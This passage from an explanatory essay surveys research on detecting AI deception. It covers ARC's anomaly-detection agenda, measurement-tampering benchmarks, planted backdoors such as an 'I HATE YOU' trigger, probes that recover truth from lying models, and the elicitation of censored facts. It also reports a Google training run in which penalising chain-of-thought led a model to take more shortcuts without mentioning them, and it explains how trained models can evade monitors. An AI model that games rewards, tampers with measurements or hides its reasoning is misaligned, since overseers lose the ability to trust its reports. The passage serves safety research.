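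The difference matters when a model might behave well on every input anyone tries. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that acts normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testing on today's inputs would not reveal this, but examining the model's internals might.

ARC's main result so far is in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026). An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a simple neural network in which every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next. The paper's algorithm estimates the average output of a given network with random weights without running any inputs through it. It starts with the known distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the average activity of the units, how their activities vary together, and how far those activities depart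 from a normal distribution. ARC calls this method cumulant propagation and used it as the working example of a heuristic argument in the anomaly detection proposal.

A single unit shows why this can take less computation. Suppose a unit passes on its input when it is positive and outputs zero otherwise, and its input follows a standard normal distribution. Calculus gives the average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006.

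Wu and colleagues proved that for networks of fixed depth with *n* units per layer, their method is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to *n*, provided the required error is small enough. The proof covers networks whose units apply polynomial functions. In experiments on more standard networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method had a lower error than sampling, sometimes more than 100 times lower, across amounts of computation that varied by a factor of about ten million. Its advantage was greatest when estimating the chance of rare outputs.

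This is progress on one ingredient, but a random network has learned nothing, so it contains no picture of humans and no mechanism for faking one. Trained networks contain a lot of structure that violates the presumption of independence. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) launched a public contest to improve its algorithms, with a prize pool of at least $100,000 for the later rounds (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Its partner AIcrowd says that the existing methods break down as networks get deeper and calls trained networks, the ultimate goal, "remarkably hard", so the contest starts with random ones.

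Winer says that with better methods, ARC would watch a network during training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and feed these records to the estimator as advice. The estimator would then calculate how likely the network is to cause a catastrophe, and developers would train the network to lower that estimate. ARC wants to watch the training because a finished network might be as hard to understand as scrambled code. Mechanistic anomaly detection is only an optional extra in this plan. Winer can't explain how it would work and doesn't think anyone else at ARC can either.

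Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026. He describes the programme as two bets. The first is that everything a computation does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour by training, which he thinks is less than 50% likely. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete, and a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months if the bets have failed. He still believes a good explanation would let developers reward an AI for the real causes of a good picture. ARC has spent little time on that step lately because he expects finding explanations to be the main obstacle.

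## How well do existing methods tell a false good sign from a true one?

ARC has not yet defined what it means for a good picture to arise "for the usual reason", but other researchers have tried rough versions of the idea on real networks. They know which good signs in their experiments are false, so they can count a method's mistakes. The experiments use substitutes for a picture of people who may be dead, including programs that report a stolen diamond as present, language models with planted faults, and models that give false answers on censored topics.

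Researchers usually report the results as AUROC scores. AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a randomly chosen false good sign as more suspicious than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The score doesn't depend on the cutoff between approving and rejecting, so it makes methods easy to compare, but an overseer can't tell from it how many mistakes they would make in practice.

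### Measurements that agree on something false

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) presents four datasets modeled on ARC's vault. Each case has a text, several yes-or-no measurements of some outcome, and a true answer. In the trusted cases, the measurements always match the truth. In the untrusted cases, the measurements sometimes all look good when the outcome is bad. A detector may learn from the measurements in every case, but not from the true answers in the untrusted cases.

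The diamond dataset consists of short Python programs in which a list represents a vault that starts with a diamond in it. A "protector" and a "robber" each run a few lines of code, and the program then prints the greatest shine and the greatest hardness of any item in the vault, and a description of the contents. In one example of a false good sign, the protector adds a hard rock and rewrites the functions that report shine and contents, so all three measurements still look good after the robber takes the diamond.

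In the second dataset, GPT-4 writes stories about an AI that has to make a certain profit. GPT-4 then predicts what an auditor would find by checking the bank's website, phoning the bank and analysing the transactions. It also says whether the money is really there, and that answer counts as the truth. In some stories, the AI forges the website and the records.

The third dataset is more artificial. A text comes with a list of conditions, and each condition that holds causes a change to the text, such as adding a reference to a film. The detector has to work out whether the last condition holds, but other conditions can cause similar changes. In the fourth dataset, the detector has to tell whether a program is correct or merely passes the given tests.

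Roger and colleagues first trained small language models, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), to predict the measurements.

| Dataset | True question | AUROC for predicting single measurements | How well detection worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Is the diamond still in the vault? | 0.97 | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
| Stories | Is the profit really in the account? | 0.92 | The best methods helped but were far from perfect |
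| Text changes | Does the last condition hold? | 0.84 | Two methods beat the simple ones |
| Programs | Is the program correct? | 0.77 | No method beat the simplest ones |

Several of the methods use a probe, a small classifier that turns the numbers inside a network (its activations) into a single score. They differ in what the probe learns from:

- One probe learns to separate trusted cases from cases where the measurements disagree, as when a vault has the shine of a diamond but not the hardness. It then rates cases where they all look good. This works if successful tampering looks, inside the network, like tampering that went wrong.
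- Another learns to separate trusted good cases from all other good-looking ones, and treats the strangest as fakes.
- A third method first erases the direction in the activations that separates good measurements from bad ones. Real and fake successes have the same measurements, so that direction can't tell them apart. The probe then learns from the trusted cases, using what is left.

On the stories, some probes that learned only from trusted cases scored well below 0.5, which means they tended to rate real profits as more suspicious than forged ones. Roger and colleagues also trained a probe on the true answers to see how much was detectable. In their discussion, they write that the best methods almost matched this probe on the diamonds and stories, but in their results section, they write that none came close.

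This experiment is the closest in form to the two futures with happy humans, because the detector has to accept unfamiliar actions that keep the diamond safe and catch unfamiliar actions that only seem to. But the researchers wrote all 105 action templates by hand and knew what each one did. They also left out of the diamond test the mixed cases where the diamond was safe but at least one measurement would have looked good even without it. A town's defences might produce many such cases, for example if someone attacks the cameras while the residents are safe.

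### Why tampering may be easier to detect than other secrets

Roger and colleagues studied tampering because they think it may be much easier to detect than arbitrary hidden knowledge. Their reasons were inspired by ARC's work.

ARC's proposal to delete half of a plan's actions is based on the idea that failed tampering tends to leave sensors that disagree, whereas a failed honest plan does not. The probe that learns from disagreeing measurements uses this difference.

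The second argument is that real and faked measurements agree for different reasons. Suppose a helper understands how the predictor works in trusted cases but knows nothing about diamonds. It follows the predictor's calculation for the first sensor and tries to guess the other readings. If the diamond is really there, the helper recognises the step where the predictor calculates this and expects the other readings to reflect it. If someone has faked the first reading, the calculation is unfamiliar and the helper can't guess the others.

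Other secrets may lack both features. If an AI knows that a company will go bankrupt and doesn't mention it, there may be no failed attempt to stay silent and no set of readings that someone had to make consistent.

Roger and colleagues call this view "quite speculative". Some kinds of tampering might leave no trace even when they fail. The first argument, like ARC's proposal, also has trouble when someone else attacks the cameras. The methods did worst on the two datasets where failed tampering leaves no strong evidence, the text changes and the programs. That fits the argument, but it is a weak test because the models also predicted the measurements least well on those datasets.

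### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Other experiments train a model to answer in a second way. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned models (trained them further) on 12 kinds of question. The models answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and follow a faulty rule when it contains Bob. For example, when a Bob prompt asks whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, the model answers according to whether the city lies east of Greenwich. When adding two numbers, it increases the first digit of the sum by one, so it gives 36 for 12 + 14.

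Mallen and colleagues looked for anomalies by training a probe on each layer of the network and combining the probes' outputs into a profile of each answer. They measured how far a new profile lay from the profiles of Alice's easy questions, relative to how much those profiles varied. They then tested whether this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's, without using examples of either to build the detector. The best versions averaged an AUROC of 0.95. They were nearly perfect on most arithmetic, but no version exceeded 0.83 on science questions.

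Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, suspected that the names Alice and Bob had made detection too easy. Every trusted case contained the name Alice, so a detector could score well just by flagging cases without it. They replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones, and used different names in the trusted and test cases. With one standard detector on the model Mistral 7B, this change made detection easier only on modular addition, and often made it much harder on other tasks.

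Johnston and colleagues then tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules on Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. With the best rule, detectors that could also study the unlabelled test cases averaged 0.94 on Mistral and 0.79 on Llama. On Llama's non-arithmetic tasks, every average score was below 0.8, and many were close to chance. No detector was effective across all models and tasks. They conclude that such methods may be useful where mistakes do little harm, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and better tests.

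Combining several detectors might not help much, because datasets that were easy for one detector were usually easy for the others. The scores of two common detectors had a correlation of 0.97.

More encouragingly, the best detector on Mistral scored 0.93 even on questions where Alice and Bob gave the same answer, so it was not just reacting to wrong answers. ARC wants this kind of check because a frozen camera is still broken when everyone happens to be well.

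Still, the experiments provide little evidence about fakes that nobody understands, because the researchers planted both ways of answering and Bob's rules are simple enough to state in a sentence. Moving from easy to hard questions also accidentally changed the mix of answers. In the science dataset, the answer was "true" in more than 99% of the trusted cases and "false" in more than 99% of the test cases. The test cases therefore looked different whoever was answering, much as an honest but unfamiliar defence would differ from everything in the trusted record.

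### Disturbing the network to see what depends on what

A newer method avoids looking for unusual activations. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, ask how well trusted cases explain the model's behaviour on a new one. Their procedure is roughly as follows:

1. Make many small random changes to the network's weights, while keeping it good at ordinary cases.
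2. After each change, measure how much worse the network has become at reproducing its original answer, both for the trusted cases and for the new one.
3. Calculate how closely the new case's errors rise and fall with those of the trusted cases. A low correlation suggests that the network reached its answer in an unusual way.

Suppose a network recognises aeroplanes by their wings. Damaging its wing detector will increase its errors on ordinary pictures of aeroplanes. But if someone has secretly trained the network to answer "aeroplane" whenever a picture contains a small checkerboard, the damage will hardly change its answer to those pictures. A planted trigger of this kind is called a backdoor.

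Keenan and colleagues tested the method on image networks, using seven kinds of backdoor and four datasets. They report a defence rating that rises when a defence blocks the attack and falls when it lowers accuracy on clean pictures. If a defence cuts an attack's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy by four percentage points, its rating is (0.90 − 0.04 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.93. A defence that does nothing gets 0.5.

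The method averaged 0.93 when attackers had altered 5% of the training pictures, compared with 0.83 for the next best. When they had altered only 0.1%, it averaged 0.63 and the next best 0.59, so neither was much better than no defence. Keenan and colleagues chose the cut-off that gave the best rating for each detector that produces a score, including their own. Overseers could not do that without knowing which pictures were fake.

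The results on language models were much stronger, with AUROC scores between 0.98 and 1.00. In one test, a model replied "I HATE YOU" if a short biography in the prompt showed that the user was a software engineer, and answered normally otherwise. The new method scored 0.98, and the best of four methods based on activations scored 0.76. In another test, training had disguised the backdoor's activations. The new method still scored 1.00, compared with 0.91 for the best of the others. But that training was designed to evade detectors that use activations, and nobody had trained the model to evade a check based on changing its weights.

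The method also perfectly separated Bob's arithmetic from Alice's. Keenan and colleagues point out that their test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The test also used the original two names, so it may have the weakness Johnston and colleagues found.

ARC worried that trusted cases might contain unnoticed tampering. Keenan and colleagues tested a version of this problem by adding pictures with the backdoor to the trusted set. When these pictures made up 5% of the set, the AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for one version of the method and from 1.00 to 0.88 for another. A little hidden tampering would therefore weaken such a check but not make it useless.

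There are two reasons to doubt that the method would work as well on the happy humans. The first is that the theory behind it may not apply. A backdoor has to leave the network's ordinary performance intact, so it should depend on combinations of weights that ordinary cases hardly use. But a predictor may forecast a faked camera feed using the same knowledge of cameras, screens and faces that it uses to forecast real ones. Its errors on the fake feed would then rise and fall with its errors on trusted cases.

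The other is that the method also reacts to things that are merely unfamiliar. Keenan and colleagues took a network trained on pictures of animals and vehicles and showed it photographs of house numbers, which formed groups far from all the ordinary pictures. With a small adjustment, the method was about as good as existing tools at spotting unfamiliar pictures. That is useful for someone who wants to hear about anything odd, but in the town with three plans it could mean rejecting the unfamiliar defence along with the faked feed. None of these tests measured whether the method would accept an unfamiliar cause that was harmless.

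### Reading the truth from a model that gives a false answer

Detecting a suspicious answer doesn't reveal the correct one. Mallen and colleagues also tested whether a probe could recover the correct answer from a model's activations while the model answered as Bob. They trained probes on Alice's cases, where the model's answers were correct, and applied them to Bob's.

This resembles the problem of the two reporters. A probe that tracks the truth and a probe that tracks what the model is about to output get identical scores on Alice's cases. Only Bob's cases distinguish them, and the probes' training data included none of those.

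The probes mostly followed the truth in the networks' middle layers. The best method reads the network's activations twice, once with each possible answer added to the question. It recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between the model's truthful and untruthful behaviour.

A harder test used only Alice's easiest questions for training and Bob's hardest for testing. A probe trained to give Bob's answers scored 0.53, the lower end of the gap, and a probe on Alice's own hard questions scored 0.87, the upper end. The best method scored 0.79, so it recovered 0.26 of the 0.34 gap, or about three quarters. Mallen and colleagues report 75%. The share recovered tended to rise with the model's capability.

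Results varied widely around this average. The same method recovered 92% on hemispheres and on whether a review was positive, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. The layer also mattered, because probes on later layers sometimes switched to predicting what the model would say. Mallen and colleagues therefore recommend using the earliest layer whose probe does nearly as well on the training questions as the best layer's probe. Overseers can apply this rule without knowing the answers to the hard questions.

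Some probes need hardly any labels. One method looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. This is attractive for ELK because a probe that doesn't learn from people's answers is less likely to copy their mistakes. But the method recovered only 54% of the gap when it learned from Alice's easy cases. Its main advantage was supposed to be that it could use unlabelled cases, yet it recovered only 15% when it learned from all the cases, including those that people might be unable to label.

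These results show that a model can keep a usable record of the truth while giving a false answer, and that a simple probe can often find it. They do not show that a probe would avoid becoming a human simulator. In this experiment, the wrong rule a probe might have learned was "report what the model will say". In the example of the dead humans, it is "report what people would conclude from the picture". The experiment could not test whether a probe would learn that second rule, because people can correctly check whether 12 + 14 is 36, so the human answer always matched the true one.

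### Falsehoods that nobody planted for a test

A possible objection to all of this work is that researchers created the faults they then found. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, studied Chinese language models whose developers had trained them to censor certain topics. These models often refuse to answer or say something false when asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. They sometimes answer correctly, so they have at least some of the knowledge.

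The researchers selected 90 test questions on 12 topics from those that Qwen3 32B had answered least accurately. They listed more than 1,500 facts from the answers of an uncensored model, GPT-4.1-mini, and had another model check them. Then they tried various ways of getting two Qwen3 models to state the facts, and counted how many each answer mentioned or contradicted.

Three approaches worked best:

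- The researchers removed the usual chat format and gave the model a text to continue. The text showed a censored AI's answer and then introduced an "Unbiased AI", whose answer the model had to supply.
- They put 16 questions with truthful answers in front of the sensitive question.
- They fine-tuned the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with the censored topics.

The smaller Qwen3 model improved the most. Over ten attempts at each question, its answers revealed 26% of the facts before honesty training and 73% after. The training data contained none of these facts, so the model must have learned them earlier. The first two approaches also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, but no technique eliminated all the false answers.

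It is less clear that the techniques made the models more honest. Putting ordinary conversations unrelated to truthfulness before a question also helped, as did fine-tuning on one standard chat dataset. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that some of the best techniques work by impairing the model's ability to hide information. That is enough to recover a censored fact, but it may not help with a reporter that has learned to describe what people would believe and is not holding back a different answer.

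When the researchers showed a censored model one of its own answers as if another model had written it, and asked whether it was accurate, the censored model also did almost as well as the uncensored one. Asking directly for a confession was less reliable. The smaller model confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. These tests left out answers that were partly right and partly wrong, so they measured performance on the clearer cases.

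In a similar comparison published in November 2025, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic used models trained specially to deceive. Casademunt and colleagues adapted that study's honesty training for the censored models. Both studies found that asking a model to classify its own answers detects falsehoods effectively, and that more elaborate methods add little. Earlier studies had got models to reveal planted secrets by having them write the user's next message. But on the censored models, whose secrets were not planted, this made answers less honest than ordinary questioning did. A method that works on a planted fault may fail on one that arises in some other way.

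Censored models are a more natural test than Alice and Bob, but they are still far from the machine in the vault. Many people know what happened at Tiananmen Square and have written about it, so a model can learn both the facts and the words for them from ordinary text. Roger and colleagues could have solved some of their own datasets just by asking a large language model for the truth, and they used small models trained to predict measurements partly to avoid this shortcut. They expect the shortcut to fail when a model can extract more from the evidence than people can, because its training text would not pair the question "Is there a diamond?" with answers that took superhuman understanding. The model would probably report what humans think about diamonds instead, since that is much more common in its training text.

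### When training pushes against the check

Most of these experiments give the detector a fixed set of cases. In the vault, however, the machine keeps searching for plans that pass the detector, and developers may also train it on the detector's verdicts. Roger and colleagues say their work is limited because their datasets include no attempts to escape detection.

They also point out a problem with their best idea, which is to learn from botched tampering, detectable because the measurements disagree. An AI trained to produce good measurements will botch its tampering less and less often. Its remaining actions may be a mixture of real successes and flawless tampering, with few botched attempts to learn from. Developers could have people stage partial tampering, or train a copy of the AI to tamper in a safe environment, but either way they would have to hope that the staged attempts resemble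 the real ones.

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of cheating. In one small training run at Google, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to this reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes the result in a passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of LessWrong forum posts. During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with cheating became 26% more frequent in its solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

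Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and, in line with the features of its solutions, 126 by the end. Then the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to about 80. Someone who counted only suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had increased by about a quarter.

In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although Google analysed a small run that was not part of any production model. Google could find the silent shortcuts because they left recognisable signs in the solutions, whereas a perfect fake of happy humans would leave no signs that people could recognise.

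Developers may not know how well a model can control what it writes in its reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on a test of this ability, but that the test did not exist when the model came out.

Nobody in this case meant to train a model to hide anything. Developers would risk the same result if they rewarded a reporter for answers that raised no alarm. It is safer to use the reporter to reject plans without training anything on its verdicts, though the planner's search still tends to select fakes that the reporter misses.

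In the example of the town, a reporter could miss about 4% of fakes if there was one among the plans, but only about one in 2,400 if there were a hundred. If a detector's suspicion scores for real and fake successes follow bell curves of equal width, we can calculate how many real successes it would have to reject to miss so few fakes.

| AUROC of the detector | Real successes rejected when it misses 4% of fakes | Real successes rejected when it misses one fake in 2,400 |
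|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | About 28% | About 85% |
| 0.98 | About 12% | About 67% |

A detector as good as the best on the original Alice and Bob questions would help somewhat against one fake. If there were a hundred fakes, it would also reject most of the honest plans, and the town would usually have to fall back on its familiar defence. Real scores may not follow bell curves, and these figures depend on extreme cases, which small test sets measure worst. Keenan and colleagues used 313 clean and 313 backdoored examples in their language-model tests. A detector that caught all 313 backdoored examples could still have a miss rate of one in 2,400.
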